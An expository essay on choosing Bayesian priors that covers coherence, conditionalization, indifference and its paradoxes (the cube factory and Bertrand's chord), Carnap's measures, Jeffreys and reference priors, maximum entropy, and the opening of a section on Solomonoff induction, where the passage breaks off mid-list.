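# Choosing a prior for a rational agent: where priors come from, whether one can be neutral, and what an agent must already know about itself

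## What a prior is and what it decides

A prior is the set of credences an agent has before taking some body of evidence into account. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The term "prior" comes from Bayesian epistemology, which holds that credences should obey the mathematics of probability and change in a definite way when evidence comes in. Both requirements presuppose that the agent already has some credences. As List (2012) complained in *Reasons for (prior) belief in Bayesian epistemology*, the theory is precise about how to get from earlier beliefs to later ones but offers little help in telling a well-justified starting point from an unreasonable one.

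### Coherence

Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, this means that no credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a broader claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and who will pay for bets in proportion to her credences. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so she is certain to spend $105 and collect $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One objection is that a person who hates gambling may refuse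 a good bet however confident she is. Some Bayesians argue from accuracy instead, because for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible case.

Coherence concerns only how credences fit together. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.25 in its negation is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone with 0.01 and 0.99.

### Bayes's rule and conditionalization

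Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory, gave the rule for learning, called conditionalization, in a passage that Rescorla (2016) quotes. After an agent observes a fact, her credence in any other claim should equal the credence she previously had in that claim given the fact. She assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1. If she thought one remaining possibility twice as probable as another, she still does. Her credences before the update are her prior, and those after it are her posterior.

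Bayes's rule is the formula for the calculation. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the credence the agent gives to the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. The formula is an algebraic identity among credences the agent has at one time. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes this identity from the further claim that she ought to adopt the left-hand side as her new credence once she learns $E$, which is a claim about how to behave over time.

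For comparing two hypotheses there is a handier version. Divide the formula for one by the formula for the other, and $P(E)$ cancels:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did. Titelbaum (2022) points out in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* that it often comes straight from the content of the hypotheses, since a hypothesis about chances already includes a probability for each outcome. But nobody can easily say how probable a given measurement would be if general relativity were false, because there are so many ways for it to be false. Likelihoods can therefore be uncertain too, but priors remain uncertain even when the likelihoods are settled.

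### One coin, three agents

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. Three agents agree that these are the only possibilities, and they see eight heads in ten tosses. The weighted coin has probability $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, about 0.0067, of producing the exact sequence they saw. The fair coin has probability $0.5^{10}$, about 0.00098. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6.9 in favour of the weighted coin, and each agent multiplies her prior odds by it. The last column of the table supposes that heads keep coming at the same rate, 32 in 40 tosses.

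| Prior that the coin is weighted | Prior odds | After 8 heads in 10 | After 32 heads in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.87 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After ten tosses one agent is fairly sure that the coin is weighted, while another thinks it about fourteen times more likely to be fair. They saw the same tosses, agree on what each hypothesis predicts, and made no mistake in the arithmetic. (The agent at 0 will stay there for good, since zero times anything is zero.)

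The prior has just as large an effect in ordinary use. Titelbaum describes a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. A doctor who starts at even odds ends up 90% confident that the patient is ill, while one who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends up below 1%. A doctor can look up how common the disease is, but there may be no such figure for a coin out of a stranger's pocket or a new theory of gravity.

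A prior can also determine whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers an agent's credence. In an example from the discussion site LessWrong, ten balls are drawn without replacement from a barrel of red and white balls, and six are red. One agent began by believing that each ball had been coloured independently, with the same unknown probability of being red, and she spread her credence evenly over the possible values of that probability. By Laplace's rule of succession, her credence that the next ball is red rises from 0.5 to 7/12, about 0.58. Another agent began certain that the barrel held exactly ten red balls and ten white. Four of the remaining ten balls are red, so her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Both agents conditionalized correctly, but the first had an inductive prior and the second an anti-inductive one. An agent will therefore expect more of what she has seen only if her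 prior already inclines her to, because coherence and conditionalization don't require it.

### Everyday priors and ur-priors

The agent who assigned a probability of 0.01 to the coin being weighted may have had an excellent reason. Perhaps she has handled thousands of coins and found very few weighted ones. Her 0.01 is then a prior relative to the ten tosses and a posterior relative to her earlier experience. Most priors in practice are like this, because the posterior from one inquiry serves as the prior for the next. People who talk of "updating their priors" are using the word loosely, since they are updating their credences.

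In the early years after the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, physicists analysed each collision of black holes with priors meant to express ignorance about masses and spins. Once they had a catalogue of collisions, they could estimate how masses and spins vary across the population and use that estimate as the prior for a single event. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich 2026) describes one such event, GW170729. Under the old prior, the analysis excluded the possibility that the black holes had no net spin along the axis of their orbit. With the population prior, the same signal was compatible with no net spin, and the estimate for one of the masses dropped from 45 to 38 times the mass of the Sun. The new prior rests on far more data, but to infer it the physicists still needed a model of how populations vary and a prior over the settings of that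 model.

Every prior that incorporates evidence depends on an earlier prior. Philosophers end this regress with the ur-prior, an idealised prior held before any evidence at all. Titelbaum calls it a hypothetical prior and uses it to divide an agent's opinions into two ingredients, her total evidence and the epistemic standards by which she turns any body of evidence into credences. The ur-prior represents the standards, and conditionalizing it on her total evidence gives the credences she should have now.

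It is less clear whether anyone ever has an ur-prior. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, distinguishes several meanings philosophers have given the term. The most literal is the agent's initial credences, those she had when she began to exist. But an agent who has always existed had no initial credences, and one who began to exist may have had evidence from the start. David Lewis, for example, identified a person's evidence with the possibilities her present experience and memory leave open, and on that account nobody is ever without evidence.

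Others use the term for any function that fits the agent's history, so that her credences at every time equal that function conditional on the evidence she then has. This avoids the question of what credences she started with. But one slip in reasoning can leave her with a history that no single function fits, and then the rule doesn't determine what she should believe. Meacham favours a version in which the ur-prior represents evidential standards, roughly what the agent finds plausible apart from her evidence, together with further requirements of rationality. On this version, an agent who has slipped should return to her standards, or to the nearest rational approximation to them, and work out again what her evidence supports. The theory is unfinished, because someone has to say what the nearest approximation is, and perhaps also how standards may change. For most purposes, the ur-prior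 is best taken as a way of isolating what evidence did not contribute to an agent's opinions, rather than as a state that anyone must once have been in.

### The problem of the priors

The three agents with the coin all have coherent priors, and if those priors are ur-priors, no hidden difference in evidence explains their disagreement. Whether any of them is making a mistake depends on whether rationality demands anything of a prior beyond coherence, a question philosophers call the problem of the priors. In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023), who is sympathetic to broadly Bayesian accounts of evidence, regards justifying a starting perspective as the most significant obstacle for any such account.

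Subjective Bayesians, classically Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, answer that rationality requires only coherence. They still don't think a prior can be chosen carelessly. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) quotes Richard Jeffrey's protest that a subjective probability is a person's actual judgment, "not something fetched out of the sky on a whim." Conditionalization also forbids an agent to swap priors whenever she dislikes where the evidence is leading. Some subjective Bayesians compare their theory to deductive logic, because a Bayesian can say what follows from a prior without vouching for it, just as a logician can with a set of premises.

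The probability axioms allow many unreasonable credences. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) describes "irrational Ira", who is certain from the outset that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira is coherent because he gives credence 0 to everything incompatible with these claims, and conditionalization then requires him to stay certain of them through any evidence that is logically consistent with them. The axioms also allow a more everyday case that Patrick Suppes gave in 1955, in which a man has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones, yet gives probability 2/3 to getting rotten grapes on his next visit.

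Subjective Bayesians can partly reply that the influence of the priors tends to wash out as shared evidence accumulates, as the last column of the coin table illustrates. Savage proved a version of this in 1954 for cases like repeated draws from an urn. Provided that the investigators give some credence to the truth, their opinions converge on it, and so on each other, with probability 1. This is reassuring for the agent who started at 0.01, but it is a result about the limit. An agent who gave the weighted coin one chance in a million would still give it a probability of only about 0.002 after 32 heads in 40 tosses. More generally, Titelbaum points out that for any finite body of evidence, any hypothesis that the evidence neither proves nor refutes, and any posterior strictly between 0 and 1, some coherent prior yields that posterior. And in the more ambitious convergence theorems, the "probability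 1" is the agent's own credence, so they establish that she should be certain of reaching the truth, but not that she will reach it.

Objective Bayesians require more of a prior than coherence. Titelbaum uses the name for the strongest form of the view, in which only one ur-prior is rational. Total evidence then fixes a unique set of credences, so two agents with the same evidence can differ only if one of them has made a mistake. In the coin example, such a Bayesian might say that an agent with no reason to favour either hypothesis must give each 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name more broadly, for anyone who thinks a prior should be free from bias as well as coherent, and notes that prominent objective Bayesians, including Rudolf Carnap and E. T. Jaynes, did not commit themselves to a single permissible prior.

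Many Bayesians hold intermediate views. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) classifies them by the principles they accept. Moderate subjective Bayesians require coherence and the Principal Principle, roughly the requirement that an agent who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. They reject any requirement to spread credence evenly in the absence of reasons. All three coin agents already satisfy the Principal Principle, since it fixes their likelihoods but does not constrain their priors. Beddor finds the intermediate principles too weak for a similar reason. A rule against certainty about contingent matters would exclude Ira's prior, but not that of a cousin with credence 0.99 in the green cheese hypothesis. Beddor would add a test of reliability, and Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*,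 would start from norms on posteriors and work backwards to priors.

Ira's case is a good reason to think that coherence is not enough, but the claim that exactly one prior is right needs a separate argument. Titelbaum doubts that science requires a single right prior, because good scientists disagree about how to draw conclusions as well as about the conclusions themselves, and where they do agree, a common biology and culture may explain it.

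The dispute mixes three questions. The first is what generates a prior. The figure of 0.5 for the coin might come from a rule, from a habit of mind or from nowhere in particular, and even a definite rule can favour some hypotheses over others. The second is whether any prior is neutral. An even split favours neither of the two hypotheses about the coin, but it gives no probability to the coin landing heads 70% of the time, so it is neutral only between the hypotheses that somebody had already listed. The third is what a prior settles about the agent who has it. All three agents treated "the coin landed heads" as something they could simply observe. Each assumed, without learning it from the tosses, that she was watching this coin and not another, that her eyes and memory could be trusted, and that the ten tosses she recalled were the ten that took place.

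## Priors built from ignorance: indifference, symmetry and entropy

An agent who wants a prior that does not depend on her hunches might try to base it on her ignorance. If she knows of nothing that favours one possibility over another, arguably her prior should not favour one either. Several rules put this idea into practice, and statisticians often call the resulting priors "objective". Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, uses the word in the modest sense that an algorithm determines the prior rather than anyone's beliefs, though someone still has to choose the algorithm's input.

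### The principle of indifference

The oldest of these rules is the principle of indifference. Jacob Bernoulli had a version of it, and the economist John Maynard Keynes stated it under its present name in 1921. It says that an agent who knows of no reason to expect one alternative rather than another should give them all the same probability. If there are $n$ alternatives and exactly one is true, each gets $1/n$, so each face of an ordinary die gets 1/6.

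The answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, which philosophers call the choice of partition. Suppose she is about to unwrap a book and wonders whether its cover is red. If her list is "red" and "not red", red gets 1/2. If it is "red", "blue" and "some other colour", red gets 1/3. She might reply that "some other colour" lumps several alternatives together and that the list should contain only basic ones. But as *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out, even a problem that comes with a finite list of outcomes may not come with the right list to be indifferent over. (The same difficulty arises when the alternatives are the observers an agent might be.)

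Bickel gives an example in which it is wrong to divide probability equally among the obvious possibilities. A hidden mechanism builds shapes at random until one comes close to one of the five Platonic solids, which then serves as a die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. A 20-sided die takes more coincidences to build than a 4-sided one, so anyone who knows about the mechanism should think the 4-sided die more probable, even though giving each die a probability of 1/5 looks neutral. An agent can therefore have no opinion about which die she will get and still know something that makes an even split unreasonable.

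The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. In Bas van Fraassen's standard example, from 1989, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. An agent who knows nothing else about the factory wants the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm.

- If she treats the side as uniform between 0 and 2 cm, the answer is 1/2.
- The area of a face lies between 0 and 4 cm², and a side of at most 1 cm means an area of at most 1 cm². If she treats area as uniform, the answer is 1/4.
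- The volume lies between 0 and 8 cm³, so treating volume as uniform gives 1/8.

These three answers are about the same event. More generally, a uniform prior over the $k$-th power of the side gives $(1/2)^k$, so choosing a suitable positive $k$ can produce any answer strictly between 0 and 1. The agent cannot be neutral about side and volume together, because a uniform prior over volume puts seven eighths of its probability on sides longer than 1 cm. A contributor to the online discussion *significance of cube factory paradox* adds that describing the sides as "randomly distributed" when stating the puzzle already settles it.

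The principle is sometimes put in terms of similarity: alternatives that are similar in a certain respect should get equal prior probability. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses the cube factory to show that the tricky part is explaining which respect counts. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, puts the point mathematically. On a continuum, the agent first needs a measure $\mu$, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities. Only then can she give equal probability to sets of equal size, by setting

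$$P(A) = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(X)},$$

where $X$ is the set of all the possibilities. In the cube factory, length, area and volume supply different measures.

Defenders of the principle often reply that such questions are incomplete, and that each way of completing them has a single answer. Shackel quotes van Fraassen's response that the principle was supposed to complete them. If someone has to tell the agent which quantity is uniform, she no longer needs a principle to find her prior. This seems to be a sound objection to indifference as a complete rule for choosing priors. It does not rule out a more limited rule, on which an agent who already has a measure, and no further information, assigns equal probability to sets of equal size.

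### Ten heads in ten tosses

The choice of partition can also determine whether an agent learns anything from experience. Suppose a coin of unknown origin lands heads ten times in a row, and two agents want the probability of heads on the eleventh toss. Both applied the principle of indifference before the first toss.

One of them was indifferent over the coin's bias $\theta$, its chance of landing heads, and spread her credence evenly over the values from 0 to 1. If the bias is $\theta$, the probability of ten heads is $\theta^{10}$ and the probability of eleven is $\theta^{11}$. She averages each over her prior and divides:

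$$P(\text{heads next} \mid \text{10 heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{11}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{10}\,d\theta} = \frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12}.$$

The same calculation works for $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. Since $\int_0^1 \theta^a(1-\theta)^b\,d\theta = a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$, almost everything cancels and the answer is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, the rule that gave 7/12 for the barrel of red and white balls.

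The other agent was indifferent over sequences. Eleven tosses can come out in $2^{11} = 2048$ ways, and she gave each of them a probability of 1/2048. Ten heads in a row rule out all but two sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails. These are still equally probable, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2, as it would be even after a million heads.

| | Uniform over biases | Uniform over sequences |
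|---|---|---|
| Ten heads in ten tosses | 1/11 | 1/1024 |
| One particular sequence with five heads | 1/2772 | 1/1024 |
| Five heads in any order | 1/11 | about 1/4 |
| Heads next, after ten heads in ten | 11/12 | 1/2 |

The sequence-uniform prior is the same probability distribution as certainty that the coin is fair and its tosses are independent, even though it looks like complete ignorance. An agent who has it gives no credence to any bias other than 1/2, so no sequence of tosses can raise her credence in another bias. The agent who began with a uniform prior over biases does learn, but she was not neutral about sequences. Before the first toss, she thought ten heads in a row 252 times as probable as any particular sequence with five heads and five tails. That initial preference for sequences of mostly heads or mostly tails is the inductive bias that lets her learn.

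### Carnap's two measures

Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice in the 1940s, when trying to build a logic of induction. He worked with simple formal languages that have names for individuals and predicates for their properties. In such a language, a state-description specifies which individuals have which properties, while a structure-description specifies only how many individuals there are of each kind.

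The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* considers a language with four individuals and one predicate, $B$. It has 16 state-descriptions but only five structure-descriptions, one for each possible number of individuals that are $B$, from 0 to 4. The measure Carnap called $c_W$ gives each state-description 1/16. His preferred measure, $c^*$, gives each structure-description 1/5 and divides that equally among its state-descriptions. Only one state-description makes all four individuals $B$, so it receives the whole 1/5. Six make exactly two of them $B$, so each receives 1/30. If the individuals are tosses and $B$ means "heads", $c_W$ is the sequence-uniform prior, and $c^*$ gives the same predictions as Laplace's rule.

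Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, rejected $c_W$ after considering a universe of 101 individuals. Even when the first hundred all have a property, $c_W$ still assigns probability 1/2 to the 101st having it. Carnap wrote that adopting this measure would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future."

Carnap thought that only the consequences of $c^*$ could justify it. He did not appeal to indifference, which he thought led to contradictions and had to be abandoned. He also saw no reason of principle to weight structure-descriptions equally, because their logical features differ conspicuously. His choice of $c^*$ therefore rests on a judgment about how an agent ought to learn, which ignorance doesn't supply.

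Carnap did insist on one neutral principle, symmetry. Swapping the names of individuals should not change any probability. De Finetti arrived at the same condition, under the name of exchangeability, but didn't treat it as a demand of logic. Since $c_W$ and $c^*$ are both symmetric, symmetry gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In a language with infinitely many individuals, it guarantees only that seeing one $B$ never makes the next less probable, not that it makes the next more probable.

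The predictions of $c^*$ also depend on the vocabulary of the language. Let $k$ be the number of basic kinds that the predicates can distinguish, and let $w$ be the number of those kinds that have the property in question. If $s_1$ of the $s$ individuals observed so far have the property, the probability that the next one has it is

$$\frac{s_1 + w}{s + k}.$$

With "heads" as the only predicate, $k = 2$ and $w = 1$, so ten heads in ten tosses give a probability of 11/12, about 0.92, that the next toss is heads. Adding an irrelevant predicate, such as whether somebody nearby was whistling, makes four basic kinds, two of which are kinds of heads, and the probability drops to 12/14, about 0.86. A third predicate lowers it to 14/18, about 0.78. Carnap thought some dependence of this kind was an advantage over Laplace's rule, which starts every property at 1/2. Laplace's rule would therefore give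 the same initial probability to having all of three properties as to having at least one of them. $c^*$ gives these 1/8 and 7/8. An agent who uses $c^*$ still has to decide which predicates belong in her language before she has seen anything.

By 1952 Carnap had replaced the single measure with a family of them, governed by a number $\lambda$:

$$\frac{s_1 + \lambda w/k}{s + \lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent move more slowly from her initial probability towards the observed frequency. Setting $\lambda = k$ gives $c^*$, and letting $\lambda$ grow without limit gives $c_W$. At the time, Carnap compared switching inductive methods to replacing a saw or car that no longer satisfies its owner, though he later wanted more principled grounds for the choice.

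### Transformation groups and Bertrand's paradox

Carnap's symmetry concerned the names of individuals. The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied the same kind of reasoning to every circumstance that a problem's statement leaves open. His test case was a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s. Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

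Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. He gave three answers, and each seems to follow from indifference. If one end of the chord is fixed and its direction is uniform, the probability is 1/3. The other two answers use the fact that a chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, it is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require only that rotating the circle make no difference. For each probability from 0 to 1, some distribution that meets this requirement yields it.

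In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that 1/2 is the only correct answer. He thought an agent should be indifferent between problems, meaning that she should assign the same probabilities in any two problems that leave her in the same state of knowledge. He considered indifference between events dangerous, because people's intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so the solution must stay the same when any of them changes. Jaynes called the set of such changes a transformation group. He pictured the chord as the part of a long straw that lies across a circle on the floor, and looked for the probability density $f$ of the chord's midpoint.

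1. Turning the circle must make no difference, so $f$ depends only on the midpoint's distance $r$ from the centre.
2. Changing the size must make no difference. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around the same centre, and the two problems must have the same solution apart from scale. For a circle of radius $R$, this forces $f(r) = q\,r^{q-2}/(2\pi R^q)$ for some positive number $q$. The probability of a long chord is then $(1/2)^q$, the same family of answers as in the cube factory.
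3. Shifting the circle must make no difference. One straw can cross two overlapping circles and mark a chord on each, and an observer of either circle must give that event the same probability. This holds only if $q = 1$, so the probability is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a circle five inches across and tossed broom straws onto it. In 128 successful tosses, the chord lengths matched the predicted distribution with what Jaynes called an "embarrassingly low" chi-squared, a measure of misfit. To explain the match, he argued that a distribution that violated the symmetries would differ between neighbouring circles, and that a person too clumsy to be sure of hitting a circle could hardly produce such differences consistently.

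Jaynes's result for tossed straws is impressive, but Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries also support Bertrand's other answers. Suppose the experimenter pins each straw to a dart, throws the dart, and turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle shifts a little, the dart still marks the midpoint, but of a different chord. With loose straws, the line stays the same and its midpoint changes. For the darts, invariance under shifts therefore requires $q = 2$, which gives 1/4. In another of Drory's procedures, the experimenter spins a needle to choose a point on the circumference and spins it again to choose a direction. The answer should not depend on which way the experimenter faces at each spin, and this invariance gives 1/3. What a symmetry requires thus depends on how the chord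 is selected, which Bertrand did not specify. Shackel similarly objects that Jaynes solved a more specific problem than Bertrand's.

Jaynes admitted that he could not see how to apply the method unambiguously to another old puzzle. We know only that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes suggested that the problem is so underspecified that no solution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

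An agent could also try being indifferent over the procedures. An even split over Bertrand's three gives 13/36, but there are infinitely many others. Shackel argues that averaging over all of them requires a measure on the set of probability distributions, that there is no natural one, and that the paradox therefore recurs a level up. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, has an answer to part of this. Any average that does not favour one part of the range of possibilities over another part of the same size comes out uniform, so the agent doesn't have to choose among such averages.

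But this answer takes sizes for granted, and Sassoli de Bianchi proves that it must. If a probability distribution on an interval stays the same however someone cuts the interval into equal pieces and rearranges them, it must be uniform. If someone then squeezes the first half of the interval into the first quarter and stretches the rest to fill the gap, the first quarter ends up with probability 1/2, so the distribution is no longer uniform. No distribution is therefore neutral under both kinds of change. A companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), concludes that indifference always presupposes a notion of size from some other source. Sassoli de Bianchi takes it from the physical object that determines the chord: a stick gives 1/2, two pebbles on the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble inside the circle gives 1/4. An agent who knows that clumsy people are tossing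 straws has a good reason to answer 1/2, but that reason comes from her knowledge of the world.

### Jeffreys's rule and reference priors

The statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 to take the notion of size from the experiment. Suppose that an experiment will produce data $x$, with probability $p(x \mid \theta)$ if an unknown quantity has the value $\theta$. Jeffreys's prior is

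$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}, \qquad I(\theta) = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} \log p(x \mid \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

The expectation $E$ is over the data the experiment would produce if $\theta$ were the true value. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how well the data would distinguish $\theta$ from nearby values, on average. Roughly, two narrow ranges of $\theta$ get equal probability if the experiment can distinguish the same number of values in each.

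The attraction of the rule is that relabelling makes no difference. If $\phi$ is another way of expressing $\theta$, as volume is another way of expressing side, the chain rule gives $I(\phi) = I(\theta)\,(d\theta/d\phi)^2$. Taking square roots,

$$\sqrt{I(\phi)} = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|,$$

which is exactly how a probability density changes when someone switches variables. Two agents who apply the rule to side and to volume therefore end up with the same prior. For a fixed number of tosses of a coin, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which leans towards biases near 0 and 1. The probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is then $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, so ten heads in ten give 21/22.

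The cube factory is still a problem for Jeffreys's rule, because the agent cannot apply the rule without a planned measurement, and the prior depends on which measurement she plans. If she plans to measure each cube with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the prior is uniform over side length, and a side of at most 1 cm has probability 1/2. If the cubes are solid iron and she plans to weigh them on scales whose typical error is the same at every weight, the prior is uniform over volume, and that probability is 1/8.

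The prior even depends on when she plans to stop. Suppose that one agent decides to toss a coin ten times and gets a single head, on the last toss. Another decides to toss until the first head, and it comes on the tenth toss. They have seen the same sequence, and for both of them its probability is $\theta(1-\theta)^9$. Starting from a common prior, they would reach the same posterior. But Jeffreys's rule gives them different priors:

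| Plan | Fisher information | Prior proportional to | Heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss ten times | $10/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ | $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | 3/22, about 0.14 |
| Toss until the first head | $1/[\theta^2(1-\theta)]$ | $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | 2/21, about 0.10 |

(Statisticians call the number of heads under the first plan binomial, and the number of tosses under the second negative binomial.) The prior for the second, open-ended plan is also improper: its total is infinite, so it does not represent anyone's credences until a head has appeared. A statistician who wants a standard way to report one experiment may accept all this, but it is much harder to accept in an ur-prior, because an agent's opinion of a coin before any evidence should not depend on when she intends to stop tossing it.

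José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979 and developed them with James Berger. A reference prior is the one that the data would be expected to change the most if the experiment could be repeated many times. In well-behaved problems with one unknown quantity, this is Jeffreys's prior. With several unknowns, the statistician must also rank them by how much she cares about each, and the ranking can alter the result. For measurements that follow a bell curve with unknown mean and unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, Jeffreys's formula applied to both at once gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, while the usual reference prior is proportional to $1/\sigma$.

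### Maximum entropy

An agent is rarely completely ignorant. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is meant for cases in which she knows something, typically an average, that is not enough to determine her probabilities. The entropy of a distribution over a list of outcomes is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally probable. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the agent adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows. If she knows only the list of possible outcomes, this gives the same result as the principle of indifference.

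Jaynes's standard example is a die whose average over a great many rolls was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The agent knows nothing else about it and wants probabilities for the next roll. She has to maximise $H$ subject to two constraints,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6} i\,p_i = 4.5.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives a solution of the form $p_i \propto x^i$, so each face is $x$ times as probable as the one below it. An average of 4.5 requires $x$ to be about 1.45, which gives the first row of the table.

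| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Uniform prior over the die's chances | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |

The vast majority of long sequences of rolls that average 4.5 contain roughly the maximum entropy proportions, about 5% ones, 8% twos and so on up to 35% sixes. An agent who started with equal credence in every sequence and then conditionalized on the average would therefore arrive at the figures in the first row. Her prior is the die's version of the sequence-uniform prior that left an agent at 1/2 after ten heads.

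The second row comes from an agent who started instead with a uniform prior over all the ways the die might be weighted, that is, over all sets of six chances that add up to 1, and conditionalized on the same average. Her probabilities differ slightly from those in the first row. She thinks a five about 9% more probable, for instance. The average of 4.5 doesn't favour either row, so a preference between them has to come from a view about which possibilities to weight equally.

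The cube factory problem returns when entropy is extended to continuous quantities. Simply replacing the sum in the formula with an integral makes the maximum-entropy distribution depend on whether cubes are described by side or volume. Jaynes instead measured entropy relative to a background density $m(x)$, as $-\int p(x)\log[p(x)/m(x)]\,dx$. This removes the dependence on the choice of variable, but when there are no constraints the solution is $m$ itself. The agent would therefore already have to know whether $m$ is uniform over side, area or volume.

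### What the agent has to choose first

Each of these rules is neutral in some respect, and each needs an input that it cannot supply.

| Rule | Neutral with respect to | What the agent chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | the entries on a list, or sets of equal size | the list, or the measure of size |
| Carnap's $c^*$ | the names of individuals, and the structure-descriptions | the predicates of the language |
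| Transformation groups | changes that leave the problem the same | which changes those are, and how they act |
| Jeffreys's rule | the way of expressing the unknown quantity | the experiment, including when to stop |
| Reference priors | the same, for one unknown quantity | the experiment, and a ranking of the unknowns |
| Maximum entropy | outcomes that the constraints do not distinguish | the outcomes, the constraints and any background density |

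Sometimes the agent has good grounds for her choice. Card players know a good deal about shuffling. Jaynes pointed out that they rely on all orders of a shuffled deck being equally probable, and suspect the shuffling if the hands turn out otherwise. Carnap had no such knowledge when he chose $c^*$ and relied on his view of how a reasonable agent learns, so neither choice was based on ignorance alone.

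An agent cannot use an even split to avoid choosing which hypotheses to list, even if it includes every hypothesis that anyone could state. That list would be infinite (first hypothesis, second hypothesis and so on), and no equal probability for each hypothesis makes the total one, since any positive value gives an infinite total and zero gives a total of zero. A prior over such a list has to favour some hypotheses over others, for example by giving more weight to the simpler ones.

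## Priors that cover every computable hypothesis

An agent cannot give equal probability to every hypothesis on an infinite list, but she can give each one a positive probability, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the total is 1. She might therefore hope to avoid restrictive assumptions by including every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes the standard textbook's hope that such a prior "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, and argues that it does not.

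### Building a mixture

Suppose the agent watches a sequence of bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and gives a probability for each bit before she sees it. We can encode most data as bits, so this setup applies broadly, though the choice of encoding can affect the predictions. She builds her prior in three steps.

1. She lists her hypotheses, $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3$ and so on. Each is a probability distribution over sequences, so that $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that the data will begin with the finite sequence $x$. One hypothesis might be a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Another might be that the bits are the binary digits of π, which gives probability 1 to the correct opening digits and 0 to anything else.
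2. She gives each hypothesis a positive weight $w(i)$, which is her prior credence in it. The weights add up to 1.
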